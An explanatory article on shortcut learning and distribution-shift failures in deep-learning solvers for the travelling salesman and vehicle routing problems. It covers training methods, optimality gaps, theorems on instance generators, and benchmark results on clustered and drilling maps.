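# Shortcut learning and distribution-shift failures in deep reinforcement learning solvers for combinatorial problems

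## What is a learned solver, and what would count as a shortcut in one?

Solving a combinatorial problem means picking the best of a finite but very large number of arrangements, such as the possible orders in which a van could visit its customers. Operations researchers have spent decades writing algorithms for such problems by hand. The current wave of research on solving them with neural networks began in 2015, and from 2017 much of it used deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to achieve a better score. In *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers*, Ba, Lin and colleagues (2026) counted 344 neural methods for routing problems alone.

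These networks do well on random problems like those they were trained on, but they often do worse on problems from a different source. One explanation is that they have learned shortcuts, meaning rules that work only because the training problems happen to share some regularity. To judge this explanation, we need to know what the networks compute, how training changes them, and what evidence would distinguish a shortcut from an ordinary weakness.

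### Two routing problems

The usual test case is the travelling salesman problem (TSP), where the goal is to find the shortest closed tour that visits every city once. In the version that most learned solvers use, the cities are points x₁, …, xₙ in a square of side 1. A tour π is an ordering of the cities, and its length L(π) is the sum of the straight-line distances between consecutive cities, including the return from the last to the first.

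If four cities sit at the corners of the unit square, only three different tours exist. The one around the edge has length 4, and the two that cross the middle have length 2 + 2√2, or about 4.83. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ tours, too many to check one by one. The TSP is also NP-hard, and no known algorithm finds the best tour for every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of cities. Even so, there are good conventional solvers. The exact solver Concorde has handled an instance of 109,399 cities, though *Learning the Travelling Salesperson Problem Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Joshi, Cappart and colleagues, 2020) reports that the run took 7.5 months.

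The capacitated vehicle routing problem (CVRP) adds a depot, a demand for each customer, and vehicles with limited capacity. Each customer is visited exactly once, each route starts and ends at the depot, and the aim is to minimize the total distance. Suppose the depot is on a straight road. Customer A is 3 km east and needs 4 crates, B is 4 km east and needs 5, and C is 2 km west and needs 3. If a vehicle holds 10 crates, one route can serve A and B (8 km) and another can serve C (4 km), for a total of 12 km. If it holds only 8, A and B no longer fit on one route, and the shortest total rises to 18 km even though the customers are in the same places. An instance therefore includes how tight the capacity limit is, as well as the locations.

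### How a constructive solver builds a tour

A constructive solver builds its solution one city at a time. Improvement solvers, the other large family, start from a complete solution and keep changing it. Most later work builds on the Attention Model (AM), introduced in *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2018). The AM has an encoder, a decoder and a mask.

The encoder turns the two coordinates of each city into a vector of 128 numbers. Three attention layers then revise each vector using all the others, so that a city's final vector carries information about its surroundings as well as its position. The order of the cities in the input makes no difference. The encoder runs once per instance.

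The decoder runs once per step. It combines the average of all the city vectors with the vectors of the first city and the most recent one. It needs no record of the cities in between, because the remaining problem is always to find a path from the current city through the unvisited ones and back to the start. The decoder then computes a score between −10 and 10 for each city from this combined vector and the city's own vector.

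The mask then sets the score of every visited city to minus infinity, and a softmax function turns the remaining scores into probabilities. If three cities remain with scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The solver picks a city, moves there, and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of its choices gives p(π | s), the probability that the solver produces tour π on instance s.

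For the CVRP, the encoder also receives each customer's demand as a fraction of vehicle capacity, and the decoder receives the vehicle's remaining capacity. The mask also excludes any customer whose demand exceeds the remaining capacity, and it prevents two depot visits in a row. Because of the mask, even an untrained AM returns a legal solution to either problem, so it can fail only by adding extra distance. This does not hold for every combinatorial problem, because many practical constraints are too complicated for a simple mask, as Kool and colleagues point out.

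### How training works

Training adjusts the network's parameters θ so that the expected tour length goes down. The usual method is REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. For one instance s, the gradient of the expected length is

∇J(θ | s) = E[ (L(π) − b(s)) · ∇ log p(π | s) ]

where the expectation runs over tours that the solver itself samples, and b(s) is a baseline, an estimate of how long a tour one should expect on this instance. Say the baseline is 5.0 and the solver samples a tour of length 4.6. The bracket is −0.4, and since training moves against the gradient, the step makes that tour more probable. A tour of length 5.5 gives +0.5 and becomes less probable. The score attaches to the tour as a whole, and no label marks which of its individual choices were good ones.

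The baseline matters because even the best tour is long on some instances, and without a baseline, training would penalize the solver for hard instances and reward it for easy ones. Kool and colleagues used as their baseline the tour that the best network so far produces when it always picks the most probable city. After each epoch (a fixed block of training), they compared the current network with the baseline network on 10,000 separate instances and replaced the baseline network only if the improvement was statistically significant.

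Kwon, Choo and colleagues (2020), in *POMO*, found a simpler baseline. A closed tour has no real beginning, so any city is an equally good place to start. POMO (Policy Optimization with Multiple Optima) therefore builds N tours of the same instance from N different starting cities, and uses their average length as the baseline for all of them:

b(s) = (1/N) · [ L(π¹) + L(π²) + … + L(πᴺ) ]

If three tours have lengths 10.0, 10.4 and 10.8, the baseline is their mean, 10.4, so training reinforces the shortest, discourages the longest and leaves the middle one alone. Kwon and colleagues argue that this works better than comparing each tour with a greedy one, because random samples rarely beat the greedy tour and most of the feedback is then negative. They start tours from every city in the TSP and every customer in the CVRP. In the CVRP, however, some customers cannot come first in an optimal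 solution in the order the network follows, and nobody can tell which without solving the instance.

Berto, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *RL4CO*, write the full objective as an average over instances drawn from a distribution P(x), which researchers must choose. The standard choice is the uniform distribution, which places each point independently and uniformly at random in the unit square. Kool and colleagues chose it because it was neither easy nor artificially hard and let them compare results with earlier solvers. For the CVRP, they also drew each demand uniformly from the whole numbers 1 to 9 and fixed the capacity at 30, 40 or 50 for instances of 20, 50 or 100 customers, so a vehicle can serve about six, eight or ten average customers. Later work mostly kept such settings. Gao, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Generalizable Neural Solvers for Vehicle Routing Problems*, observe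 that most methods train on uniform instances of at most 100 nodes and test on the same distribution.

The main alternative to reinforcement learning is supervised learning, in which the network is trained to imitate an existing solver. A program such as Concorde first computes optimal tours for a large set of instances. At each step of each tour, training then raises the probability that the network assigns to the next city in the optimal tour. This feedback is much more detailed than in reinforcement learning because every choice has a correct answer, but it requires solving all the training instances first.

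Joshi and colleagues trained identical networks by reinforcement learning and by imitation. The reinforcement learning networks did better when each built a single tour by always taking the most probable city, both on instance sizes from the training range and on larger ones. The imitation networks did better when they could explore many candidate tours and keep the best. Imitation had led them to put less probability on any one choice, which hurts a single attempt but gives a search more alternatives to explore.

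Six constructive solvers recur throughout this literature: AM, POMO, ELG, INViT, BQ and LEHD. ELG, by Gao and colleagues, adds a second, local scoring network to POMO. *INViT*, by Fang, Song and colleagues (2024), replaces the view of the whole map with several views of the area around the current city. BQ and LEHD both date from 2023, and Ba and colleagues list them as supervised.

| Solver | Training | What sets it apart |
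|---|---|---|
| AM | Reinforcement learning | Attention encoder and decoder, baseline from its own best version |
| POMO | Reinforcement learning | Nearly the same network as AM, many starting cities, shared average baseline |
| ELG | Reinforcement learning | POMO plus a local network that scores only the nearest available cities |
| INViT | Reinforcement learning | Encodes nested neighbourhoods of the current city, rescaled to a standard size |
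| BQ | Imitation | Decoder only |
| LEHD | Imitation | Light encoder, heavy decoder |

The last column matters when comparing results. BQ and POMO differ in architecture as well as training, so a difference between their scores is not by itself evidence about reinforcement learning.

### The optimality gap

Researchers measure a solver by its optimality gap, which is how much more its solution costs than the one from a reference solver:

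gap = 100% × (length − reference length) / reference length

If the learned solver returns a tour of length 10.3 and the reference tour has length 10.0, the gap is 3%. Published gaps are usually averages over a large test set, often of 10,000 instances. On uniform instances with 100 cities, Kool and colleagues measured a gap of about 25% for always going to the nearest unvisited city and 7.6% for farthest insertion, a better hand-written heuristic. The AM reached 4.5% when it produced one tour per instance.

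Ratios between gaps can mislead. If a solver has a gap of 1% on one set of instances and 9% on another, the gap is nine times larger on the second set. But if the reference length is 10.0 for both sets, the tour lengths are 10.1 and 10.9, a difference of about 8%. Both comparisons are correct, but the first sounds much worse. The difference in tour length is closer to what matters to a haulier, while the ratio of gaps may be more useful for judging whether the network has learned the right rule, because the gap is the part of the tour length that the solver got wrong.

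The reference solutions are not always optimal, either. Concorde finds optimal tours, but no known algorithm solves 10,000 random CVRP instances of 100 customers to optimality in reasonable time. Kwon and colleagues therefore measured their CVRP gaps against LKH3, a strong heuristic solver; HGS is another common choice. A gap measured against a heuristic can be negative. In their comparison, one learned search method reached an average total route length of 15.57 after a very long run, against 15.68 for LKH3, a gap of about −0.7%. A gap can also shrink because the reference solutions get worse. POMO's gap fell from 0.45% at 50 customers to 0.32% at 100, and Kwon and colleagues suspect that LKH3's solutions worsened faster than POMO's as the instances grew.

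The most common trap, though, is decoding, the step that turns a trained network's probabilities into a tour. Greedy decoding takes the most probable city at each step and produces one tour. Other methods sample many tours and keep the shortest, or flip and rotate the map and solve each version. On 100-city instances, a single POMO network had a gap of 1.07% with one greedy tour, 0.46% with the best of 100 starting cities, and 0.14% when it also solved eight flipped and rotated copies. For the AM, taking the best of 1,280 samples reduced the gap from 4.53% to 2.26%. In each case the network stayed the same and only the amount of search changed. Joshi and colleagues warn that heavy search can hide a network's inability to generalise, which is why they kept theirs modest. A comparison between two instance distributions is informative only if both use the same decoding.

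### What would make a rule a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to more challenging conditions. They distinguish shortcuts from two other kinds of rule that solve the training data. Overfitted rules fail even on new data from the same distribution. Shortcuts work on that data but fail on out-of-distribution data, which comes from a different random process than the training data. The intended solution works on both. In their toy example, a network learned to tell stars from moons by their position in the image, and its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed.

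*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo et al., 2024) defines shortcuts more formally. A task maps input features to target features, and F_relevant is the set of inputs relevant to solving the task as intended. A function c(fᵢ, fⱼ) from 0 to 1 measures how strongly two features correlate in the data. A correlation between a target fⱼ and a feature fᵢ outside F_relevant is spurious, however strong it is. A shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. Such correlations can be world-induced, meaning they also hold in reality (waterbirds do tend to be near water), or sampling-induced, meaning the way people collected the data created them.

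The two definitions require different evidence. Under the definition from Geirhos and colleagues, test scores can be enough if they are good on the training distribution and bad elsewhere. The definition from Steinmann and colleagues also requires showing which feature the model relies on and that this feature is irrelevant. For learned solvers, obtaining the scores is much easier than identifying the feature.

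The intended solution for a routing solver would be a rule for choosing the next city that gives short tours wherever the cities lie. Because the problem is NP-hard, we can't expect the tours to be optimal, so a gap of a few per cent from the optimum everywhere would not be a sign of a shortcut. But some users want a more specialised rule. Kool and colleagues open their paper with a scientist who plans a walk past the posters at a conference, expects the posters to hang in a regular layout, and wants an algorithm for that type of instance only. This user wants training to specialise the solver. Geirhos and colleagues themselves say that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Anyone who claims that a solver has learned a shortcut therefore has to state the target, for instance the real addresses of a delivery firm when the solver was trained on uniformly distributed points.

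The regularity is harder to identify. Some features of a map are plainly irrelevant to the best tour, such as compass direction, since rotating the map by 90 degrees changes no distances. POMO's output depends on compass direction anyway, which is why solving eight flipped and rotated copies of an instance helps. This dependence is an error rather than a shortcut. Compass direction is not correlated with good choices on uniform instances, so training had nothing to exploit.

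Nearness is harder to classify. Fang and colleagues found that in random TSP and CVRP instances the eight nearest available cities include more than 98% of the optimal next choices. Nearness is relevant because tour length is a sum of distances, but its reliability can change between distributions. For example, the best next city may be the very nearest one more often in one distribution than in another. A solver could therefore use a relevant feature but give it a weight that suits only uniform instances. Steinmann and colleagues' split between relevant and irrelevant features does not capture this well. For routing, a more useful term is "spurious regularity", meaning a pattern that goes with good solutions in the training distribution but not in the problem at large. Steinmann and colleagues would usually call such a pattern sampling-induced, because it comes from the instance generator.

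As in the stars and moons example, the ideal test breaks the suspected regularity and holds everything else fixed. For a solver, that means using instances of the same size, the same decoding, and a reference solver that still finds good tours on those instances. Few experiments are that clean, and the gap to the reference solver can widen for other reasons. Fang and colleagues argue that an encoder trained on evenly spread points will give nearly identical vectors to cities that are very close together, so the decoder can no longer tell them apart. That would hurt performance on clustered maps even if the solver had learned no spurious regularity. Training the same network on the new instances is a helpful control. If the gap then closes, the architecture can learn a good rule and the problem came from the training distribution, but this does not identify the feature the original solver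 relied on.

Solvers trained by reinforcement learning have little opportunity to overfit in the ordinary sense of adapting to the particular examples in a finite training set. Kwon and colleagues generated 100,000 new random instances per epoch for up to 2,000 epochs, or 200 million in all, and Kool and colleagues used about 128 million for most of their models. Almost no instance appears twice, so memorising one brings no advantage, and a low gap on fresh uniform instances shows that the solver has learned something about uniform instances in general. More data from the same source, the remedy for overfitting, would not help such a solver, although people sometimes describe it as "overfitted to the uniform distribution".

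Imitation learning, by contrast, reuses its training instances because labels take a lot of computation to produce. In one experiment by Joshi and colleagues, supervised networks trained repeatedly on the same 1.28 million solved instances and eventually stopped improving, while networks trained by reinforcement learning on new instances throughout kept improving. A supervised solver that does badly on clustered cities might therefore have overfitted, learned a shortcut, or both, and the first thing to check is its gap on fresh uniform instances.

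## Why can training on random instances reward a shortcut?

Reinforcement learning improves a solver's average objective value over the training distribution, so an instance that this distribution never produces does not affect the average or its gradient. An instance that appears once in a million draws has a weight of one millionth in both.

### What the average leaves out

In an invented example, two policies, or rules for building tours, are compared. Policy A has a gap of 1% on 99% of the training instances and 50% on the remaining 1%. Policy B has a gap of 2% on all of them. The average gap is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 50% = 1.49% for A and 2% for B, so training favours A. But a user whose instances are all of the rare kind would get tours 50% too long from A and only 2% too long from B. Training would favour B only if the rare kind made up more than about 2% (1 in 49) of the training instances.

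This example averages percentages, but the real objective averages lengths, which can shrink the weight of unusual instances further. Li and Zhang (2025), in *Learning-Based TSP-Solvers Tend to Be Overly Greedy*, report an average optimal tour length of 5.688 for uniform instances of 50 cities. For 50 points scattered around two parallel lines, a pattern they took from circuit-board drilling, the average is 1.965. A 10% gap therefore adds 0.57 to the tour length on a typical uniform instance and 0.20 on a typical drilling instance. Even if the training set were split evenly between the two kinds, the uniform instances would carry more weight, because closing the gap by one percentage point on them reduces the average length by almost three times as much.

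Even when a rare instance comes up, the solver may learn little from it. POMO's baseline is the average length of the solver's tours, so the calculation doesn't use the optimal tour. If the best tour has length 10.0 and all the solver's tours have lengths between 14.9 and 15.1, the update depends on differences of about 0.1 at most, even though every tour is about 50% too long.

A policy C with a gap of 1% on every instance would score better than both A and B, so the objective does not favour shortcuts in themselves. Training favours A only if it fails to reach C, for example because the network is too small or because A is much easier to find. If the rare instances have probability zero, A and C get the same score, and the architecture and the optimiser determine which one training produces.

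Results in *MixRoute* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggest that the training objective permits a network to learn a shortcut but does not force it to. Yi, Huang and colleagues take the poor results of existing solvers on new maps as a sign that the networks have mostly learned regularities of the training distribution. But they also report much better results on new distributions after changing only the normalisation layers of a POMO network, which rescale its internal vectors, and still training it only on uniform instances.

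### Why large random instances resemble one another

Uniform sampling sounds as if it should produce every sort of map. In a sense it does, but as the number of cities grows, the maps become more and more alike. The classic result is a 1959 theorem by Beardwood, Halton and Hammersley. If n cities are independent and uniform in the unit square, and L* is the length of the optimal tour, then with probability 1

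L* / √n → β as n → ∞

for a fixed constant β. Nobody knows its exact value. Numerical studies put it at about 0.7124, while the best proven bounds, from Dong and Cao (2026), in *New Bounds for the Euclidean TSP Constant*, are 0.6421 and 0.8810.

Steinerberger (2013), in *New Bounds for the Traveling Salesman Constant*, explains why one would expect such a limit. Suppose the square is cut into many small squares, and a good path through each is found and joined to the others. Each small square is itself a random instance, so the total length is roughly a sum of many similar random quantities, whose variations average out.

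The solvers in this literature usually train on 50 or 100 cities, too few for the limit to be a close approximation. The average tour length of 5.688 at 50 cities gives a ratio of 0.80, about 13% above β, probably in part because cities near the edge have neighbours on only one side. The theorem also covers only this ratio, and maps with equal tour lengths can look quite different. Still, the ratio varies a lot between kinds of map. Steinerberger gives the limit of L*/√n as β ∫ √f(x) dx for cities drawn independently from a density f. The table applies this formula to 10,000 cities, except for the grid and the line, whose values follow from simple geometry.

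| 10,000 cities in the unit square | Approximate optimal tour length |
|---|---|
| Regular 100 × 100 grid | 100 |
| Uniform at random | 71 |
| 90% of the cities in a tenth of the area | 43 |
| All on one straight line | Less than 3 |

A solver trained on uniform instances of this size would only ever see maps from the second row.

Lopsided maps are rare even in a realistic training run. With 100 uniformly random cities, the chance that at least 75 lie in the left half of the square is about 2.8 in 10 million, so a POMO training run of 200 million instances should include about 56 such maps. The chance that the run includes even one map with at least 90 cities in the left half is about 3 in a billion. Yet a delivery firm with most of its customers on one side of a river might have a map like that every day.

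Li and Zhang draw a similar conclusion from nearest-neighbour density, the share of cities that are next to their nearest neighbour on the optimal tour. This share varied less across uniform instances as the number of cities rose from 50 to 1,000, and they conclude that larger uniform instances are less representative.

### The regularities that a standard generator supplies

What could a network exploit in such data? The most obvious candidate is nearness. On a uniform map, a city's nearest neighbour is on average 1/(2√n) away and its second-nearest 3/(4√n), ignoring the edges of the square. Suppose every city could be linked to exactly those two. Each link serves two cities, so the total length would be

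n × ½ × (1/2 + 3/4) / √n = 0.625 √n

If each of n random cities in a unit square could be linked to its two nearest neighbours, the tour would be about 0.625 √n long. Beardwood, Halton and Hammersley used this as a lower bound, since no tour can be shorter in the limit of large n. The optimal tour is about 0.7124 √n, only 14% longer, so good tours on uniform maps consist largely of very short links. Li and Zhang found that about 87% of cities are next to their nearest neighbour on the optimal tour at 50 cities, so a solver that favours the nearest city will usually be right.

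Density is another regularity, because the number of cities determines it. The average distance to the nearest neighbour is about 0.05 at 100 cities and about 0.016 at 1,000. A network trained only on 100-city instances could learn to treat any city within 0.1 as close, without comparing that distance with the others on the map. A circle of radius 0.1 around a city contains about three others at 100 cities and about 31 at 1,000, so at the larger size the threshold would no longer select only a few candidates.

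The cities are also spread evenly over the square. With 100 uniform cities, a city well away from the edges has no neighbour within 0.2 (four times the average distance to the nearest neighbour) in only about two cases in a million. On a map with a dense town and some outlying villages, such isolated cities are common. The solver therefore gets almost no practice at deciding when to leave a dense area and how to return. Li and Zhang argue that nearest-neighbour distances alone are a poor guide in these transitions between dense and sparse areas.

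Vehicle routing instances have further regularities. With the standard demands of 1 to 9 and a capacity of 50, a vehicle serves about ten customers, and this hardly varies between instances. The total demand of 100 customers has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 26, so in roughly 95% of instances it would fill between nine and eleven vehicles. The network receives demands as fractions of capacity, so changing the capacity shifts its inputs. The table uses Yi and colleagues' three example capacities.

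| Capacity | Average customers per vehicle | Demand as a fraction of capacity | Demand values outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 0.05 to 0.45 | 6 of 9 |
| 50 (training) | 10 | 0.02 to 0.18 | None |
| 250 | 50 | 0.004 to 0.036 | 4 of 9 |

For example, a hypothetical solver could learn to return to the depot whenever less than a tenth of the vehicle's capacity is left. At a capacity of 50, that means fewer than 5 crates, less than the average customer wants, so this shortcut does little harm. At a capacity of 250, it can send a vehicle home with room for almost five more average customers. The intended rule is to return when no remaining customer is worth the detour. The two rules would often agree on the training instances, so training would do little to discourage the shortcut.

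The same goes for problems in which customers must be served at certain times. Yi and colleagues point out that a model trained on uniformly drawn time windows implicitly relies on every time of day being equally likely and on timing being unrelated to location. Real delivery windows, however, cluster around rush hours and business hours.

### What the theorems on generators prove

The argument so far has been about one particular generator. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, prove that there is a limit to how much writing a better one can help, at least for generators that also supply the answers.

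Their theorem concerns yes-or-no problems, such as "does this road network have a round trip of at most 500 km through all towns?" A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. In this example, the proof is the round trip. A problem is in coNP if every "no" has such a proof, and for the round-trip question nobody has found a kind of short proof that works for every "no". The theorem assumes that NP and coNP are different, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

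A sampler here is a randomised program that outputs an instance together with its correct answer. It is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, and complete if it produces every sufficiently large instance with non-zero probability. The theorem is that no sampler for an NP-hard problem can be both efficient and complete unless NP = coNP.

The random bits that the sampler uses are a short proof of the answer to the instance it produces. Anyone given those bits can rerun the sampler in polynomial time, check that it outputs the same instance, and read off the answer, whether it is "yes" or "no". NP and coNP require only that such a proof exists, not that anyone can find it from the instance alone, so the task of answering sampled instances is in both classes. If the sampler could produce every instance, the original NP-hard problem would be in both classes too, and they would be equal. So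 unless NP = coNP, an efficient sampler must miss some instances, and the ones it does produce form an easier problem.

"Easier" here means that the sampled problem lies in the overlap of NP and coNP. That overlap also contains a yes-or-no version of factoring large numbers, which is hard enough for much of modern cryptography to depend on it. Yehuda and colleagues accept that the sampled problem need not be trivial, but they show that it can be. They construct an artificial NP-hard problem for which any efficient sampler produces instances whose first bit almost always reveals the answer. They start with a set of strings that is NP-hard to recognise but that efficient programs almost never produce. Each instance is one extra bit followed by a string, and the answer is "yes" if the bit is 1 and the string is outside the set, or if the bit is 0 and the string is inside it. Sampled strings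 are nearly always outside the set, so answering "yes" exactly when the first bit is 1 is nearly always correct on sampled instances, but always wrong for strings inside the set.

That problem was designed to have a shortcut, but Yehuda and colleagues conjecture that many natural NP-hard problems behave similarly, though in a milder way. They support this with an experiment in which a network had to decide whether every result of one database query is also a result of another, whatever the database contains. They solved a small set of query pairs with a theorem prover, then made 99 variants of each pair by rewriting it in ways that preserve the answer. A network trained on 15 million examples reached 94.2% accuracy on new pairs generated the same way. Its accuracy was lower on the complete set of about 537 million pairs with two conditions per query, where always answering "no" would have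 scored over 90%. It was lower still on 250,000 pairs with ten and eight conditions, sampled directly and solved exactly.

Yehuda and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to exploit a property of the generation method. This is plausible, but they do not identify the property. The pairs with ten and eight conditions are also at the top of the training size range, so some of that drop may come from size rather than the rewriting.

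Generators of this kind are still in use. *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction* (2026) presents one for satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. It constructs formulas whose answers are known in advance, so it doesn't need to call a solver and generates data orders of magnitude faster. If the generator runs in polynomial time, the theorem implies that it must miss some formulas. But it is meant to match the structure of a chosen benchmark, which does not require covering every formula. Yehuda and colleagues also note that many applications only need an easier subproblem.

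Li and Zhang extend the argument to the TSP. Their Theorem 3 states that, unless NP = coNP, no efficient generator can produce all the instances whose nearest-neighbour density is at most δ, for a δ between 0 and 1. Leaning towards the nearest city should work worst on these instances, so the theorem would mean that no fast procedure can fully cover them in the training data. The proof reuses the random-bits argument, but it also requires that recognising low-density instances be NP-hard. Li and Zhang don't prove this and say only that the task depends on solving the TSP. Although the density is defined through the optimal tour, a proof would have to show that there is no easier way to tell whether it is low.

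### How far the theorems reach

The theorems do not apply directly to solvers trained by reinforcement learning, because such training needs no answers. Yehuda and colleagues acknowledge this, and Li and Zhang repeat it. A program that places cities at random, with coordinates rounded to a fixed number of digits, is efficient and can produce any map at that precision without computing the optimal tour. Uniform sampling can therefore produce the lopsided maps from earlier, but they are too improbable to turn up. A generator that fixes capacity at 50, however, never produces an instance with a capacity of 20, though changing one line of code could fix that. Neither gap in the training data has anything to do with NP-hardness.

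Imitation learning does need answers, but they usually come from a solver such as Concorde, which has no polynomial guarantee on its running time. The theorem's practical effect is then on the time needed for labelling, which keeps imitation training sets small.

The theorems also fit learned solvers poorly because nobody expects these solvers to be exact. Li and Zhang also prove that no polynomially large collection of fast solvers, each specialised in its own kind of instance, can solve an NP-complete problem exactly unless P = NP. Otherwise, running all the solvers and keeping the best answer would itself be a fast exact algorithm. They extend this result to approximate solutions, but only for problems where no fast approximation algorithm of the required quality exists. For the TSP in the plane, such algorithms have been known since the 1990s. They run in polynomial time and guarantee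 a gap below any chosen percentage, although they are too slow to be practical. NP-hardness therefore does not prevent a single rule from achieving a gap of 2% on every map, and it cannot explain why a trained network fails to find such a rule.

Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, try to extend the result of Yehuda and colleagues to random instances that a solver has labelled. They argue that if the sample is sparse enough, an efficient and incomplete generator could have produced the same data, so the same concerns apply. This argument is mathematically weak because a fast program could print any finite list of solved instances from memory, and we cannot use results about how difficulty grows with size to determine whether a particular list is easy.

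Geisler and colleagues' stronger, practical objection is that researchers often use one generator for both training and testing, so both sets are missing the same kinds of instances. If a solver has no bad failures on 10,000 uniform test instances, we can be 95% confident that its rate of bad failures on uniform instances is below about 0.03%, but we learn almost nothing about its rate on clustered instances. Geisler and colleagues respond by searching near known instances for small changes that make a solver fail.

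Gaps in the training data also don't determine how a network handles instances that fall within them. The same training run could produce either the solver that sends the vehicle back to the depot with a tenth of its capacity left or one that takes the remaining customers into account, with nearly the same average cost. Finding out which one a real network resembles requires testing it on instances where the two rules lead to different decisions.

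## Do travelling-salesman solvers lean on nearest neighbours?

Li and Zhang claim that TSP solvers have learned to favour the nearest city too readily, the shortcut suggested in the previous section. To test this, they measured how often the optimal tour connects nearest neighbours, built maps where it seldom does, and ran six existing solvers on them.

### Nearest-neighbour density

As a formula, the nearest-neighbour density of a map with n cities is

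ρ = (1/n) · [ I(c₁) + I(c₂) + … + I(cₙ) ]

Here I(cᵢ) is 1 if city cᵢ is next to its nearest neighbour on the optimal tour, and 0 otherwise. If several cities tie for nearest, I(cᵢ) is the fraction of them that are next to cᵢ on the tour. The density depends only on the map and its optimal tour, not on any learned solver.

At 50 cities, Li and Zhang found an average density of 0.874 on uniform maps, 0.870 on maps with normally distributed points, and only 0.757 on what they call scale-free maps. They made the scale-free maps by growing a network in which new nodes mostly attach to nodes that already have many links, setting short distances between well-connected nodes, and computing positions to match those distances. These maps have a dense centre and sparse outskirts.

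They also derive a lower bound of about 0.60 for very large uniform maps. It extends the earlier calculation in which every city was linked to its two nearest neighbours, at average distances of 1/2 and 3/4 divided by √n. The third-nearest neighbour is on average 15/16 divided by √n away. A city that misses its nearest neighbour on the tour has links at least as long as the second and third distances, so

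ρ · ½(1/2 + 3/4) + (1 − ρ) · ½(3/4 + 15/16) ≤ β

where β is the constant from the theorem of Beardwood, Halton and Hammersley. With β ≈ 0.7124, this gives ρ ≥ (27 − 32β)/7 ≈ 0.60. The derivation has a weak step, because it uses average distances for both groups of cities. The cities that miss their nearest neighbour may well be the ones whose three nearest neighbours are almost equally far away. In any case, the simulated densities are much higher than 0.60, and Li and Zhang conjecture that the average rises with n and stays above 0.87 in the limit.

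Low density is unusual in standard benchmarks too. Among 38 instances from the TSPLIB test library, only pr107 (0.756) and a280 (0.795) are below 0.80, and 16 are above the uniform average of 0.874. In a280, a drilling problem, a machine has to visit holes on a board, many of them in parallel rows. Li and Zhang based their hardest test on this pattern.

### Why parallel rows are a trap

Suppose ten points lie in two parallel rows of five. Neighbouring points in a row are 1 apart, and the rows are 0.5 apart. All ten points lie on the edge of a rectangle, so the shortest tour goes round it and has length 4 + 0.5 + 4 + 0.5 = 9.

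Each point's nearest neighbour is the one directly opposite. A solver that starts in a corner and always moves to the nearest unvisited point will cross to the other row, take one step along it, cross back, and so on. Its five crossings and four steps add up to 6.5. Returning to the start from the far end adds √(4² + 0.5²) ≈ 4.03, for a total of 10.53, which is 17% longer than the optimal tour.

The optimal tour joins opposite points only at the two ends, so four of the ten points are next to their nearest neighbour in the tour, and the density is 0.4. Longer rows still have only four such points, so the density falls towards zero.

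For their drilling instances, Li and Zhang placed 50 points on two parallel lines with a random slope and separation, shifted some points a lot and the rest a little, and rotated the result. Varying the noise produced instances with densities from 0.06 to 0.90.

### How the solvers did

The comparison also includes convolution instances from other researchers' earlier work. Each city in these instances is a uniform random point plus normally distributed noise, and the amount of noise varies between maps. All the maps have 50 cities, and Concorde computed the optimal tours.

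The table gives the average gap with greedy decoding, then with beam search. Beam search extends many partial tours in parallel and here keeps the 1,000 most probable at each step.

| Solver | Uniform | Scale-free | Drilling | Convolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSP-GNN | 4.2% / 1.4% | 14.2% / 7.6% | 40.9% / 30.3% | 19.2% / 8.7% |
| TSP-Transformer | 0.25% / 0.03% | 3.0% / 1.1% | 29.8% / 19.3% | 30.7% / 24.9% |
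| POMO | 0.37% / 0.12% | 6.1% / 2.5% | 10.0% / 5.9% | 3.5% / 1.5% |
| Pointerformer | 0.37% / 0.10% | 7.2% / 2.2% | 30.9% / 13.3% | 24.7% / 13.3% |
| CycleFormer | 0.59% / 0.06% | 13.0% / 1.9% | 70.2% / 32.5% | 72.8% / 55.1% |
| CycleFormer, large | 0.21% / 0.03% | 9.6% / 1.2% | 93.4% / 49.9% | 60.6% / 43.1% |

Every solver did worse on all three kinds of unfamiliar map. Beam search helped but left large gaps on the drilling instances. A good tour that was only slightly less probable than the greedy one would probably have survived among 1,000 candidates, so the networks must often have assigned the good tours very low probabilities.

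The larger CycleFormer beat the smaller one on uniform maps but did much worse on drilling maps. Li and Zhang take this as a warning against scaling up a model without improving its data. The warning fits only the drilling results, since the larger model also beat the smaller one on scale-free and convolution maps.

They also suspect CycleFormer of severe overfitting to uniform instances, although its good results on uniform test maps point to a shortcut instead.

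Only three of the six solvers, POMO, TSP-Transformer and Pointerformer, clearly learned by reinforcement learning. TSP-GNN comes from Joshi and colleagues, who trained networks both by reinforcement learning and by imitation, and Li and Zhang do not state which version they used. They group CycleFormer with the reinforcement learning solvers, but the title of its original paper describes it as based on language modelling. That usually means learning to predict the next item in worked examples, which would make it an imitation solver. The largest losses in the table may therefore be unrelated to reinforcement learning. Among the three solvers that clearly used it, the drilling gap ranges from 10.0% for POMO to 30.9% for Pointerformer.

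### What fine-tuning changed

Li and Zhang then fine-tuned the solvers on a mixture of three quarters uniform maps and one quarter drilling maps. This took little training compared with the original runs. TSP-Transformer was originally trained on about 2.08 billion instances and fine-tuned on 12.8 million, 0.6% as many. With greedy decoding, the gaps after fine-tuning were as follows:

| Solver after fine-tuning | Uniform | Scale-free | Drilling | Convolution |
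|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSP-GNN | 4.2% | 12.7% | 31.0% | 17.6% |
| TSP-Transformer | 0.19% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| POMO | 0.39% | 6.5% | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| Pointerformer | 0.35% | 7.0% | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| CycleFormer | 0.56% | 10.7% | 2.0% | 66.8% |
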